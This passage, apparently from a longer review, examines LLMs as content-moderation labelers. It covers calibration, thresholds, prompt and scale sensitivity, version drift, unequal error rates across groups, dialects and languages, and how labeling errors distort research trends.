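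Small changes in labels also matter more when violations are rare. The models in that study kept 95% to 96% of their labels when the researchers varied how much of the policy the prompt contained, but the detailed rules still roughly halved the number of posts they flagged. If a model flags six of every 100 posts, removing three flags halves the total while changing only 3% of the labels.

### Models that make opposite mistakes

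A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model flags too much or too little. To measure this, Yibo Hu built *Safety-Flag* from seven public benchmarks, taking about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful. Five of the benchmarks cover adversarial chatbot prompts (WildGuard), prompts that test for overcaution (XSTest), everyday moral judgments (Ethics), offensive dialogue (ToxiChat) and statements about social groups (ToxiGen). The other two, BeaverTails and Aegis, cover a wider range of harms in chatbot conversations.

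Each model had to decide whether to flag each item and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. The correct labels came from the original benchmarks. As a check, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabeled 150 items and mostly agreed with the benchmark labels, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87, though agreement was lower on Aegis.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error, before and after scaling | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
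|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.125 → 0.038 | 14% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.169 → 0.037 | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.194 → 0.051 | 21% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.198 → 0.035 | 26% | 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.125 → 0.048 | 32% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 → 0.118 | 46% | 33% |

Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, including one person's statement that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. OLMo flagged few harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. It let through a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

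Hu also tested four guards, models trained specifically to detect unsafe content. They wrongly flagged 4% to 19% of harmless items, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. But one, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

The six general-purpose models are small and old by current standards, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well today's best models perform. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model that Hu included for reference, missed nearly a fifth of the harmful items but wrongly flagged only 10% of the harmless ones. The items are also in English, and many are chatbot prompts instead of social media posts.

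Results on the balanced test set don't show how the share of correct flags falls when harmful content is rare. About 83% of Qwen2.5-32B's flags were correct on these items, but only about 5% would be correct on a feed where 1% of posts were harmful, given the same error rates. *Safety-Flag* partly addresses this by calculating each model's cost at different base rates, and OLMo has the lowest cost when harmful content is rare.

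That comparison leaves out the option of not moderating at all. At a base rate of 1%, with misses and wrongful flags counted as equally bad, OLMo would make about 10 mistakes per 100 posts, while flagging nothing would result in only one miss. OLMo would be worth using only if a miss were more than 21 times as bad as a wrongful flag. Its false-positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary posts, because several of the benchmarks deliberately include difficult harmless items.

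### Repairing confidence without changing a label

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu measured this with expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Llama's error of 0.368 means its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 37 percentage points on average.

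Temperature scaling can reduce this error. It converts the model's probability of "flag" into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides that by a number T, and converts the result back to a probability. If T is greater than 1, every probability moves toward 50%. The best T for Qwen2.5-32B was about 5.9, which turns a 99% probability into 69% and an 80% probability into 56%. Hu chose each model's T using half of the items and tested it on the other half. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

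The scaling doesn't change any labels, because these models flag an item when "flag" is more likely than "do not flag", and the scaling never moves a probability across 50%. It also keeps the items in the same order, so the model's least confident half contains the same items as before.

Decisions can still change if the platform uses another threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the platform would remove a post with a raw score of 99%, but would leave it up after temperature scaling lowers the score to 69%. It could get the same result by keeping the raw scores and raising the threshold to about 99.97%. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't give the platform any new choices, but it shows where the threshold from the cost formula should go.

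Scaling with a single temperature can't correct a model that is biased toward one answer. Llama's calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, and temperature scaling removes none of its wrong flags. To remove them, the platform would have to raise the threshold or change the model.

The correction also depends on the base rate of harm in the data used to fit it. If half the items in a test set are harmful, a well-calibrated score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. If only 1% of posts on the live feed are harmful, the odds for a post with the same score fall to 1 to 11, or about an 8% chance. A platform that treats the score as a 90% chance of harm will remove many posts that it should leave up.

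Better calibration doesn't necessarily help reviewers find mistakes. OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B had the same calibration error before scaling. When people reviewed the half of the items each model was least confident about, the error rate on the other half was 4% for Qwen2.5-32B, down from 14% overall, but 25% for OLMo, down from 32%, because OLMo made too many of its mistakes with high confidence. A large platform can't review half of all posts. If people reviewed only the least confident fifth, the remaining error rates would be 7% for Qwen2.5-32B and 29% for OLMo.

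### How the prompt moves the threshold

An LLM that outputs only "yes" or "no" still has a hidden threshold that nobody chose. Claude Haiku, for instance, flagged 22% of the news comments that Yue and Vance studied, while human raters flagged 7.6%. Any change that makes a model more likely to output "yes" lowers this threshold.

Changing the order of the answers can change how often a model flags harmless content. When Hu swapped which letter stood for "flag" and which for "do not flag", OLMo went from flagging 3% of the harmless items in the Ethics benchmark to flagging 73%. Rewording the instructions usually left a model leaning in the same direction, but it cut Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) found that reordering the options, rearranging the prompt or reversing the question changed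 10.5% to 25.4% of the same Llama model's labels. Larger models also changed some of their labels.

Wording has similar effects outside moderation. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Each asked what kind of answer a question called for, such as a number or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% across the prompts. Taking a majority vote across ten prompts made the labels more accurate and much more consistent, but cost ten times as much.

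In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested hate speech labels from seven LLMs, a mix of older and newer models. Each model labeled the same 3,000 tweets using 12 versions of the task. All versions used the same definitions, but they differed in whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

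The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and task version. Much of that range came from the choice of model. GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6%, while GPT-4o mini averaged 39.8%. The task version also mattered. Showing six tweets at a time raised the share for three models and lowered it for four, so no single correction would work for all of them.

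Asking models to state their confidence raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labeled hate speech by 1 point. A platform that adds a confidence question so it can escalate uncertain posts may therefore also change the labels. The stated confidence predicted whether a model would repeat its label better than it predicted whether a person would agree with it.

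The LLMs' labels agreed less between task versions (median kappa 0.76) than among repeated runs of the same prompt (0.91), so rerunning a prompt won't reveal how much the labels depend on the task version. People's labels also depend on how researchers present the task, but Reiter and colleagues found that the LLMs' labels varied 1.4 to 1.9 times as much. This comparison is rough because the people and the LLMs worked with different sets of versions.

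A more detailed policy can remove some of the ambiguity behind these changes. For *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote long rulebooks for harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. The harassment rulebook has more than 300 lines. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 real chatbot conversations, depending on the models and the category. With the long rulebooks, the leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 of every 1,000.

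This is good evidence that vague definitions cause some of the instability. It doesn't show that the labels are right, since models can make the same mistake. The two researchers also work for Cisco's AI security business. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes to a policy's wording can alter decisions on unchanged content, and a platform with a 300-line rulebook has many more sentences to revise.

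### Answer scales and round numbers

A numerical score depends on the scale the prompt asks for, so it may give a platform less control than it appears to. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rate the toxicity of 5,000 news comments on 16 scales. It converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range equally into not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic.

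Changing one feature of the scale moved 29% to 40% of the comments into a different category, but only 8% to 10% of movie reviews when the task was rating sentiment. Adding a detailed scoring guide made almost no difference, and more reasoning slightly reduced the changes in the open models.

Scales with negative numbers had the largest effect on toxicity ratings. On a scale from −5 to 5, the models seemed to use 0 to mean "not toxic", but 0 is the middle of that scale and converts to 0.5, which counts as moderately toxic. Some of the changes therefore came from the conversion rather than from a different assessment of the comment. A platform that converted scores the same way would still act on the wrong category. Jo and colleagues recommend a toxicity scale without negative numbers, where the lowest value means no toxicity.

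LLMs also give a few confidence values most of the time. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer knowledge and math questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct.

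If a moderation model behaved like GPT-5.2, a platform that raised its cutoff from 95 to 96 would send another 42% of the labels to reviewers. It could not send only 10% or 20% more, because so many labels share the same score.

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) counted the usable cutoffs for nine models on reading and medical questions. The models' stated confidence allowed between 1 and 13 cutoffs. Recalibration can't add any, because answers that had the same score before will still have the same score afterward. Asking each model ten narrower questions and combining the results produced more than 100 cutoffs in most cases, but this needed ten times as many calls and sometimes made a strong model worse at ranking its answers.

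### Model updates

A platform can keep its prompt, scale and cutoff the same and still get different decisions when the model changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals, and compared which proposals each version placed in its top 30%.

| Update | Change in the top 30% | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|---|
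| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | The new version was more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | No clear overall shift; many proposals changed places |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 93% of proposals received the same score |

Some of this turnover is random variation that would also appear if the same version scored the proposals twice. Research proposals are also very different from social media posts. Even so, the results show why one correction won't work for every update. If a new version scores everything higher, the platform can raise the cutoff. If the posts' ranking has changed, the platform has to score them again. If nearly all of them get the same score, it can't use that version with the existing prompt. The new Mistral model still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so someone reading its explanations might not have noticed the problem.

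A company may also change a model without telling its customers. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025) submitted the same Wikipedia passages every two weeks in the summer of 2025 to several systems, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and OpenAI's moderation service. They found unannounced changes, such as a jump in August in how often GPT-4.1 refused to repeat text about Israel. Most of their findings concern refusals, which are not the same as moderation labels. But trained classifiers have had similar problems. Kath and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective's toxicity scores shifted enough over time to change how models ranked.

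*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that consistently predicted which answers a model update would make wrong. The updates it studied included tests on coding problems. Checking only the posts the old version was unsure about could therefore miss many of the new version's mistakes.

### Tuning the threshold on local posts

Supporters of automation can reply that a platform can choose its own threshold. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100. A platform can use preset cutoffs of 20, 40 or 60 for strict, moderate or loose enforcement. It can also label a small set of its own content, try every cutoff, and keep the one that works best.

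Adjusting the cutoff works well when a model simply flags too much or too little. The score doesn't need to be a true probability, because the platform can count the mistakes at each cutoff directly. But by default, *FlexGuard* chooses the cutoff with the highest F1, which treats a wrongful flag and a missed violation as equally bad. A platform that considers one worse should choose the cutoff with the lowest weighted total of mistakes, W × (wrongful flags) + M × (missed violations), where W and M reflect how bad it considers each kind.

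The labeled set also has to reflect the live feed. If 1% of posts violate a rule, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten violations, so catching one more or one fewer changes the measured miss rate by about 10 percentage points. The platform can add posts it already suspects, but must then weight them down to their real share of the feed. Berlin and Swanda did this with their chatbot conversations.

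Changing the threshold can't fix a model that ranks posts in the wrong order. If a friendly joke scores 80 and a real threat scores 70, any cutoff that removes the threat will also remove the joke. In the study by Yue and Vance, Haiku's kappa was 0.31 even when its threshold was set to flag the right number of comments, because many of the comments it flagged were the wrong ones.

A tuned cutoff can also go out of date as language changes. *Hatevolution* (2025) found that the performance of hate speech detectors rose and fell from year to year on posts from 2017 to 2022. When the researchers tested 20 models on sentences with new words, six changed more than 10% of their labels.

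The cutoff is valid only for the model, prompt and answer scale that the platform used to choose it. If the platform rewrites a clause of its policy, it therefore needs people to label a new sample before it can rely on the old cutoff.

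## Whether errors fall equally on different groups, dialects and languages

A platform can choose a threshold that keeps its total number of mistakes low, even though most of those mistakes harm one group. It may silence members of the group by removing their harmless posts, such as friends greeting each other with a reclaimed slur, which appears as a high false-positive rate on what they write. It may also leave them exposed to abuse, such as a post calling all women sickening, and this appears as a high miss rate on attacks against them.

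Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both harms come from judging a post by its vocabulary instead of by what it does. A labeler that treats a slur as proof of hate will flag the friends' greeting but miss an insult that contains no slur. Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems.

### How one threshold produces unequal errors

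Suppose a labeler scores every post in a certain dialect 0.1 higher than the same message in standard English, and the platform removes anything above 0.8. Of 1,000 harmless posts in standard English, 10 score above 0.8 and another 30 score between 0.7 and 0.8. If the same 1,000 messages are written in the dialect, the extra 0.1 pushes those 30 over the threshold. The platform then removes 40 of the dialect posts, a false-positive rate of 4% instead of 1%.

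Raising the threshold to 0.9 for everyone would lower the dialect speakers' rate to 1%, but it would let through abuse that scores between 0.8 and 0.9. The platform could use 0.9 only for posts in the dialect, but it would then have to guess who is writing in it.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) presents a teaching tool that lets users move such a threshold and see the effect. The tool's classifier, an older model called toxic-bert, scored African-American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

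Error rates can also differ between languages. One multilingual classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested typically gave harmless test sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it flagged 42% of the French sentences and 58% of the Portuguese ones. These rates are high because the sentences were designed to resemble hate speech, for example by quoting it to object to it.

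### The same sentence about different groups

Error rates on real posts can differ between groups even when a labeler applies the same standard to each, because abuse of one group may be more subtle than abuse of another. A direct test of measurement invariance keeps the sentence the same and changes only the group it mentions.

Wang and Song ran this test in September 2026 for *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They selected 421 templates from HateCheck, a public suite of short English test sentences. Each template exists in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. 325 templates are hateful and 96 are harmless. Four LLMs labeled every version and gave a short reason for each label.

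For each hateful template, Wang and Song gave a model 1 if it missed the version about women and 0 if it caught it, then subtracted the share of the other six versions that it missed. The result is 1 if the model missed only the version about women, and 0 if it missed all seven, because the sentence was hard whoever it was about. The excess miss rate for women is the average result over all 325 templates.

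| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Excess misses, women (points) | Excess misses, immigrants (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and on harmless ones. All four models look excellent by this measure, but it doesn't show the gaps between groups. DeepSeek had the highest accuracy and the second-largest gap for women, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap. Hy4 missed about 10% of the hateful statements about women, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. Researchers first reported a gap of this kind in 2021, in classifiers built on BERT.

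The models' reasons suggest how the standard changes from group to group. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but the same sentence about trans people as aversion to a group. Its reasons showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women and caught versions about other groups. DeepSeek's did in 9 of 16. A stated reason isn't necessarily what caused the label, and Wang and Song treat it only as the model's stated standard.

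Some of these labels are defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, so a threat to murder "that woman" is not clearly an attack on women as a group, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. But this defense doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition names sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's gap for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance, although the true improvement could be as large as about 4 points.

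The definition also made Hy4 worse at catching abuse of immigrants. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In 13 newly missed cases, Hy4's stated reason was that immigrants weren't on the list. That reading follows the definition as written, so the definition is partly at fault.

Sending uncertain labels to human reviewers would not close the gap either, because the models were about as confident in their mistakes about women as in their mistakes about other groups.

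The results for harmless sentences were very different. GLM flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This comparison was uneven, because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and they accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people. On identical templates, most other gaps in false positives disappeared. GLM's excess false-positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points, and the low end of the margin of error was just above zero.

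This is good evidence that the four models rarely flag a harmless sentence just because it mentions a particular group. It doesn't show that they treat each group's own speech equally, because the identical templates leave out reclaimed slurs, which members of some groups use among themselves.

### Different systems protect different groups

The choice of model also affects which groups get protection. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, Perspective API and the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a stock phrase. About 958,500 of the sentences were hateful, some with an added call to action, and the rest were positive or neutral.

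Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 for sentences attacking Christians, and from 0.42 to 0.94 for those attacking "woke people". A platform that switched suppliers could therefore change how well it protects these groups even if its policy stayed the same.

Across all systems, attacks based on sexual orientation scored an average of 0.82, those based on race 0.79, and those based on class 0.58. Lower scores for some categories aren't necessarily errors, because the 125 groups included animal rights activists and anti-vaxxers, whom many hate speech policies don't protect.

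Fasching and Lelkes also asked the four general-purpose LLMs for both a score and a yes-or-no verdict, then estimated the score at which each model's verdict became "hate speech". This threshold differed by group. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asian people and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. For Claude and GPT-4o, it was effectively zero for some of the worst slurs, so almost any sentence containing one counted as hate speech. A platform that used the verdicts would apply different thresholds to different groups without having chosen them.

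Each moderation service seemed to use the same cutoff for every group, about 0.40 at OpenAI and 0.63 at Mistral, but decisions could still be unequal because the scores depended on the group being attacked. OpenAI's service scored attacks on Christians at 0.81 on average and the same attacks on "woke people" at 0.42, barely above its cutoff.

The systems also disagreed about sentences that praised a group while using a slur for it. When the slur targeted Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.0, and those of OpenAI's service from 0.02 to 0.14. Neither a high nor a low score is always right, because the speaker may be a friend or a bigot being sarcastic.

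### What the commercial services got wrong

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The researchers sent about five million queries in 2024, using three human-written datasets and ToxiGen, which is largely machine-generated. Most of the companies hadn't disclosed what type of model they used, so the audit is better evidence about the moderation products of that time than about LLMs.

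The same service could remove too much or too little, depending on the wording. Perspective wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, which contains many slurs, and missed 21% of the hateful ones. On ToxiGen, where the hate is mostly implied, it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless statements but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only half were toxic.

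Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the group's name was responsible by swapping neutral terms for minority and majority groups in otherwise identical sentences. Every service gave higher hate scores to terms for LGBTQ+ people than to their majority counterparts, while terms for Latino people often received lower scores. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. The newer LLMs that Wang and Song tested had few such problems with harmless sentences, so bias against the mere mention of a group may have shrunk since 2024, although the two tests differ in many ways.

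Two of the researchers also read a sample of the errors. Of the false positives from OpenAI's service, they classed 10% as reclaimed language, 7% as dialect and 6% as counter-speech, which challenges hate and often repeats it. They judged another 10% to be hateful after all, so some of the measured errors were mistakes by the people who labeled the datasets.

### Reclaimed slurs and dialect

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether eight LLM-based systems, including GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, could distinguish reclaimed uses of slurs from hostile ones. Wang and Song's identical templates leave out this kind of language. At least five members of the relevant community labeled each of the 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. No system's labels reliably matched the raters', and all eight systems did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

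Adding explanations of reclaimed and hostile use changed the models' reasons more than their decisions. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because the raters were asked to suppose the writer belonged to the group, while the basic prompt only described the task. Platforms often don't know whether a writer belongs to the group either, so the disadvantage is realistic. The models were also old by the standards of late 2026.

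Dialect causes a similar problem even without slurs. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had LLMs such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers had a higher false-positive rate on tweets in African-American English than on those in standard American English. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made the LLMs give African-American English tweets labels such as "hate" and "offensive" even more often.

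Telling human raters about a tweet's dialect had the opposite effect. Sap, Card and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on human labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. But when they told human raters that a tweet was in African-American English, the raters became less likely to call it offensive. A platform therefore can't assume that its LLM will benefit from the same context as its reviewers.

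In an earlier experiment, *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) used a small Llama model to rewrite 3,000 sentences in five varieties of English. GPT-4 Turbo changed its hate speech label on 8% to 11% of them, depending on the variety, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 20% to 23%. But the rewriting sometimes changed the meaning, which weakens the result. In one example, a wish to shoot some children became a wish to give them "a good ol' fashioned British bashing", and a different label for that sentence may be correct. Labels changed about as often for the British rewrites as for the Indian ones, so many of the changes may reflect odd rewriting more than bias against a minority.

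### Differences between languages

Sabadin and colleagues provide the best comparison across languages, because native speakers had written or checked the test sentences and labeled the same cases. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful sentences without slurs or profanity and on harmless sentences that resembled hate. The table shows the results for Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model whose developers say it covers 119 languages.

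| Language | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed | Ranking score | Native speakers' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| French | 30% | 12% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The ranking score is the chance that the system scores a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model caught less than a quarter of the implicit hate in Hindi and could barely tell it from harmless text. Yet Hindi speakers would seem to get the best treatment if the platform looked only at false positives.

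The gap between English and the other two languages, Hindi and Arabic, was wider with a larger model. Qwen3Guard-8B had a ranking score of 0.84 in English, compared with 0.73 for a version less than a tenth of its size, but both versions scored 0.54 in Hindi. In Arabic, the larger model scored slightly higher (0.59, compared with 0.55) but missed 63% of implicit hate, while the smaller one missed 50%.

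These results probably understate what a platform could achieve with the best tools, because the guard models are mainly meant to screen requests to chatbots, and Sabadin and colleagues did not test any leading general-purpose LLM. But the results show that a developer's list of supported languages is a poor guide to how well a model works in each. They also make Meta employees' complaints about errors outside English more plausible, although they are not evidence about Meta's own systems.

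*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 LLMs on sorting 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube into six categories. The comments were in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. The models performed poorly; GPT-4o mini, for example, had an F1 and a kappa of about 0.42 in one setting. But the study can't show how much of the difficulty came from the language, because it had no English comparison and some of its categories, including "offensive", "harmful" and "harassment", overlap. The models did better when the researchers removed some of these categories. The study also used only models from 2025 or earlier.

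Unlike the tests above, Hasan and colleagues' test of identity bias changed the identity that the prompt gave to the model, such as "female" or "journalist", not the group that the comment was about. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% of its labels depending on whether the prompt told it to label as a journalist, whereas the much smaller Qwen 2.5 changed fewer than 1% when the prompt switched between "female" and "not female". These results are a reason for a platform not to assign its LLM a persona, but they don't show that comments about journalists get unequal treatment.

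### Would people do better?

Human raters are biased too, and some of the classifiers' bias came from human labels. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) studied a related task, detecting anger in tweets, where GPT and BERT-based models made more than twice as many false positives on African-American English as on general American English. Raters from outside the community also relied more heavily on profanity than African American raters who spoke the dialect. Giving the decisions to whichever human reviewers are available would therefore not guarantee equal treatment.

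For languages, however, the evidence mostly counts against this reply. Sabadin and colleagues tested 55 combinations of system and language. In 51 of them, the system was reliably worse than individual native speakers at telling hate from harmless sentences that resemble it. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labeled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The comparison assumes that a platform employs native speakers, but many reviewers may have to judge languages they know less well.

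The reply still applies to the gap affecting women, because Wang and Song did not measure whether professional reviewers have the same gap. Reviewers might also dismiss an attack on women as a personal quarrel.

### Are the tests too artificial?

Template sentences are short and blunt, so an 8-point gap on HateCheck does not imply an 8-point gap on a live feed. They are useful because they isolate the effect of the group's name, which is rarely possible with real posts.

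Studies of real posts support some of the same conclusions. Okpala and Cheng tested their classifiers on tweets, and about half of the posts Chance and Chang used came directly from Twitter. Tonneau and colleagues also found large differences between languages on real tweets, partly because the detectors performed differently and partly because the volume of posts varied. The objection is therefore not a reason to dismiss the problem for dialect, reclaimed slurs or languages. It is a stronger objection to the evidence of a gap for women in current LLMs, which comes from templates and four models from Chinese companies. Repeating the test with real posts and with models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini would help show how widespread the gap is.

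### Can a platform correct the model?

A platform that knows its model is biased may still struggle to fix it, because the quick fixes in these studies mostly failed. Adding a definition left most of the gap for women, naming the dialect increased the bias, and explaining reclaimed slurs changed few decisions. Using a larger guard model did little for Arabic or Hindi.

MiniMax, however, had almost no gap for women on the same templates, so a platform worried about that problem could choose it over Hy4. But MiniMax has a different weakness: it wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. A developer could also try to reduce the gaps by retraining a model on examples labeled by native speakers or community members, though none of these experiments tested this.

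On this evidence, a platform may be able to correct a model, but it can't assume that a correction has worked. The definition meant to help women made one model miss more abuse of immigrants. After any such change, a platform has to test the model on every group again, including those the change wasn't meant to help.

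## Whether LLM labels are safe for benchmarking and research

Mistakes in pooled LLM labels can do harm because platforms act on research findings. People who would limit LLM labels to benchmarking and triage assume that pooled labels can contain many mistakes without doing much harm. But if a study showed that discussions turn nastier the longer they run, a platform might hide the deepest replies by default. If the finding were false, the platform could hide millions of harmless comments.

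As with classifier rankings, an LLM's mistakes have little effect on pooled results when they are unrelated to what the researcher is comparing. But if an LLM wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments on one news site and 15% on another, the site with fewer harmful comments can appear to have more. A larger sample won't correct this error and will make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

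### How errors can create a trend

Earlier studies, mostly using Perspective, found that toxic conversations have deeper chains of replies. Yue and Vance tested whether LLM labels show the same pattern as human labels. A comment that starts a thread has a reply depth of 0, a reply to it has a depth of 1, and so on.

Let h be the share of toxic comments that a labeler catches, and f its false-positive rate. The trend in its labels then has three parts:

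**measured trend = (h − f) × human trend + trend in false positives + trend in correct flags**

The human trend is how much toxicity changes per level of depth, according to the gold labels. The last two parts measure how far the labeler's false positives and correct flags depart from its average rates as depth increases. If its error rates are the same at every depth, both parts average zero.

If a labeler has h = 80% and f = 8%, and its error rates don't change with depth, a true rise in toxicity of 1 percentage point per level will appear in the labels as a rise of 0.72 points per level. The labels understate the trend but show its correct direction.

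Now suppose that 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, so there is no trend to find. The labeler still catches 80% of the toxic comments, but it wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at depth 0 and one percentage point more at each further depth.

| Depth | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | All comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% of 10% = 8% | 5% of 90% = 4.5% | 12.5% |
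| 3 | 80% of 10% = 8% | 8% of 90% = 7.2% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 80% of 10% = 8% | 11% of 90% = 9.9% | 17.9% |

Toxicity now seems to rise by 0.9 points per level, entirely because of false positives. The labeler's kappa is 0.58, higher than the 0.51 among HateXplain's human raters.

### Why "you" looks toxic

Claude Haiku's errors on the 1.25 million news comments followed this pattern. It flagged 12% of the harmless comments that contained no form of "you" and 51% of those that contained four or more. A single human rater, judged against the other raters, flagged 6% of the first group and 10% of the second.

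People use "you" more often when they are answering someone. A form of the word appeared in 23% of harmless comments that started a thread and 61% of those six or more levels down. Haiku therefore made more false positives deeper in a thread. Its labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 points per level, while human labels showed a slight fall of 0.12. The trend in false positives accounted for about 90% of the difference.

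This pattern alone doesn't prove that the word "you" causes the flags, since people who address each other may also be arguing. Yue and Vance therefore took a 5% sample, replaced "you" with "they" or "them" in all 24,116 comments that contained it, and had Haiku label those comments again.

The rewriting removed 67% of the gap between Haiku's trend and the human trend, and all of it when the researchers compared only comments within the same thread. Changing "they" to "you" had the opposite effect. In harmless replies at least two levels deep, it raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

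Most of the evidence suggests that Haiku was not detecting real hostility that the raters missed. Among comments that no rater had objected to in any way, Haiku's flag rate rose from 8% for those without "you" to 43% for those with four or more uses of it. Other raters, who had also seen the comment being answered, found no rise in toxicity with depth either. However, the rewriting experiment has a gap because nobody asked people whether the rewritten comments sounded milder.

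Several obvious fixes widened the gap. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered widened the gap among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Telling it that addressing someone is not in itself toxic added 0.26 points to the gap in the 5% sample, and letting it reason at length added 0.83. Having it rate comments from 0 to 100 and flag only as many as people did cut the gap to about a third of its size, but toxicity still seemed to rise.

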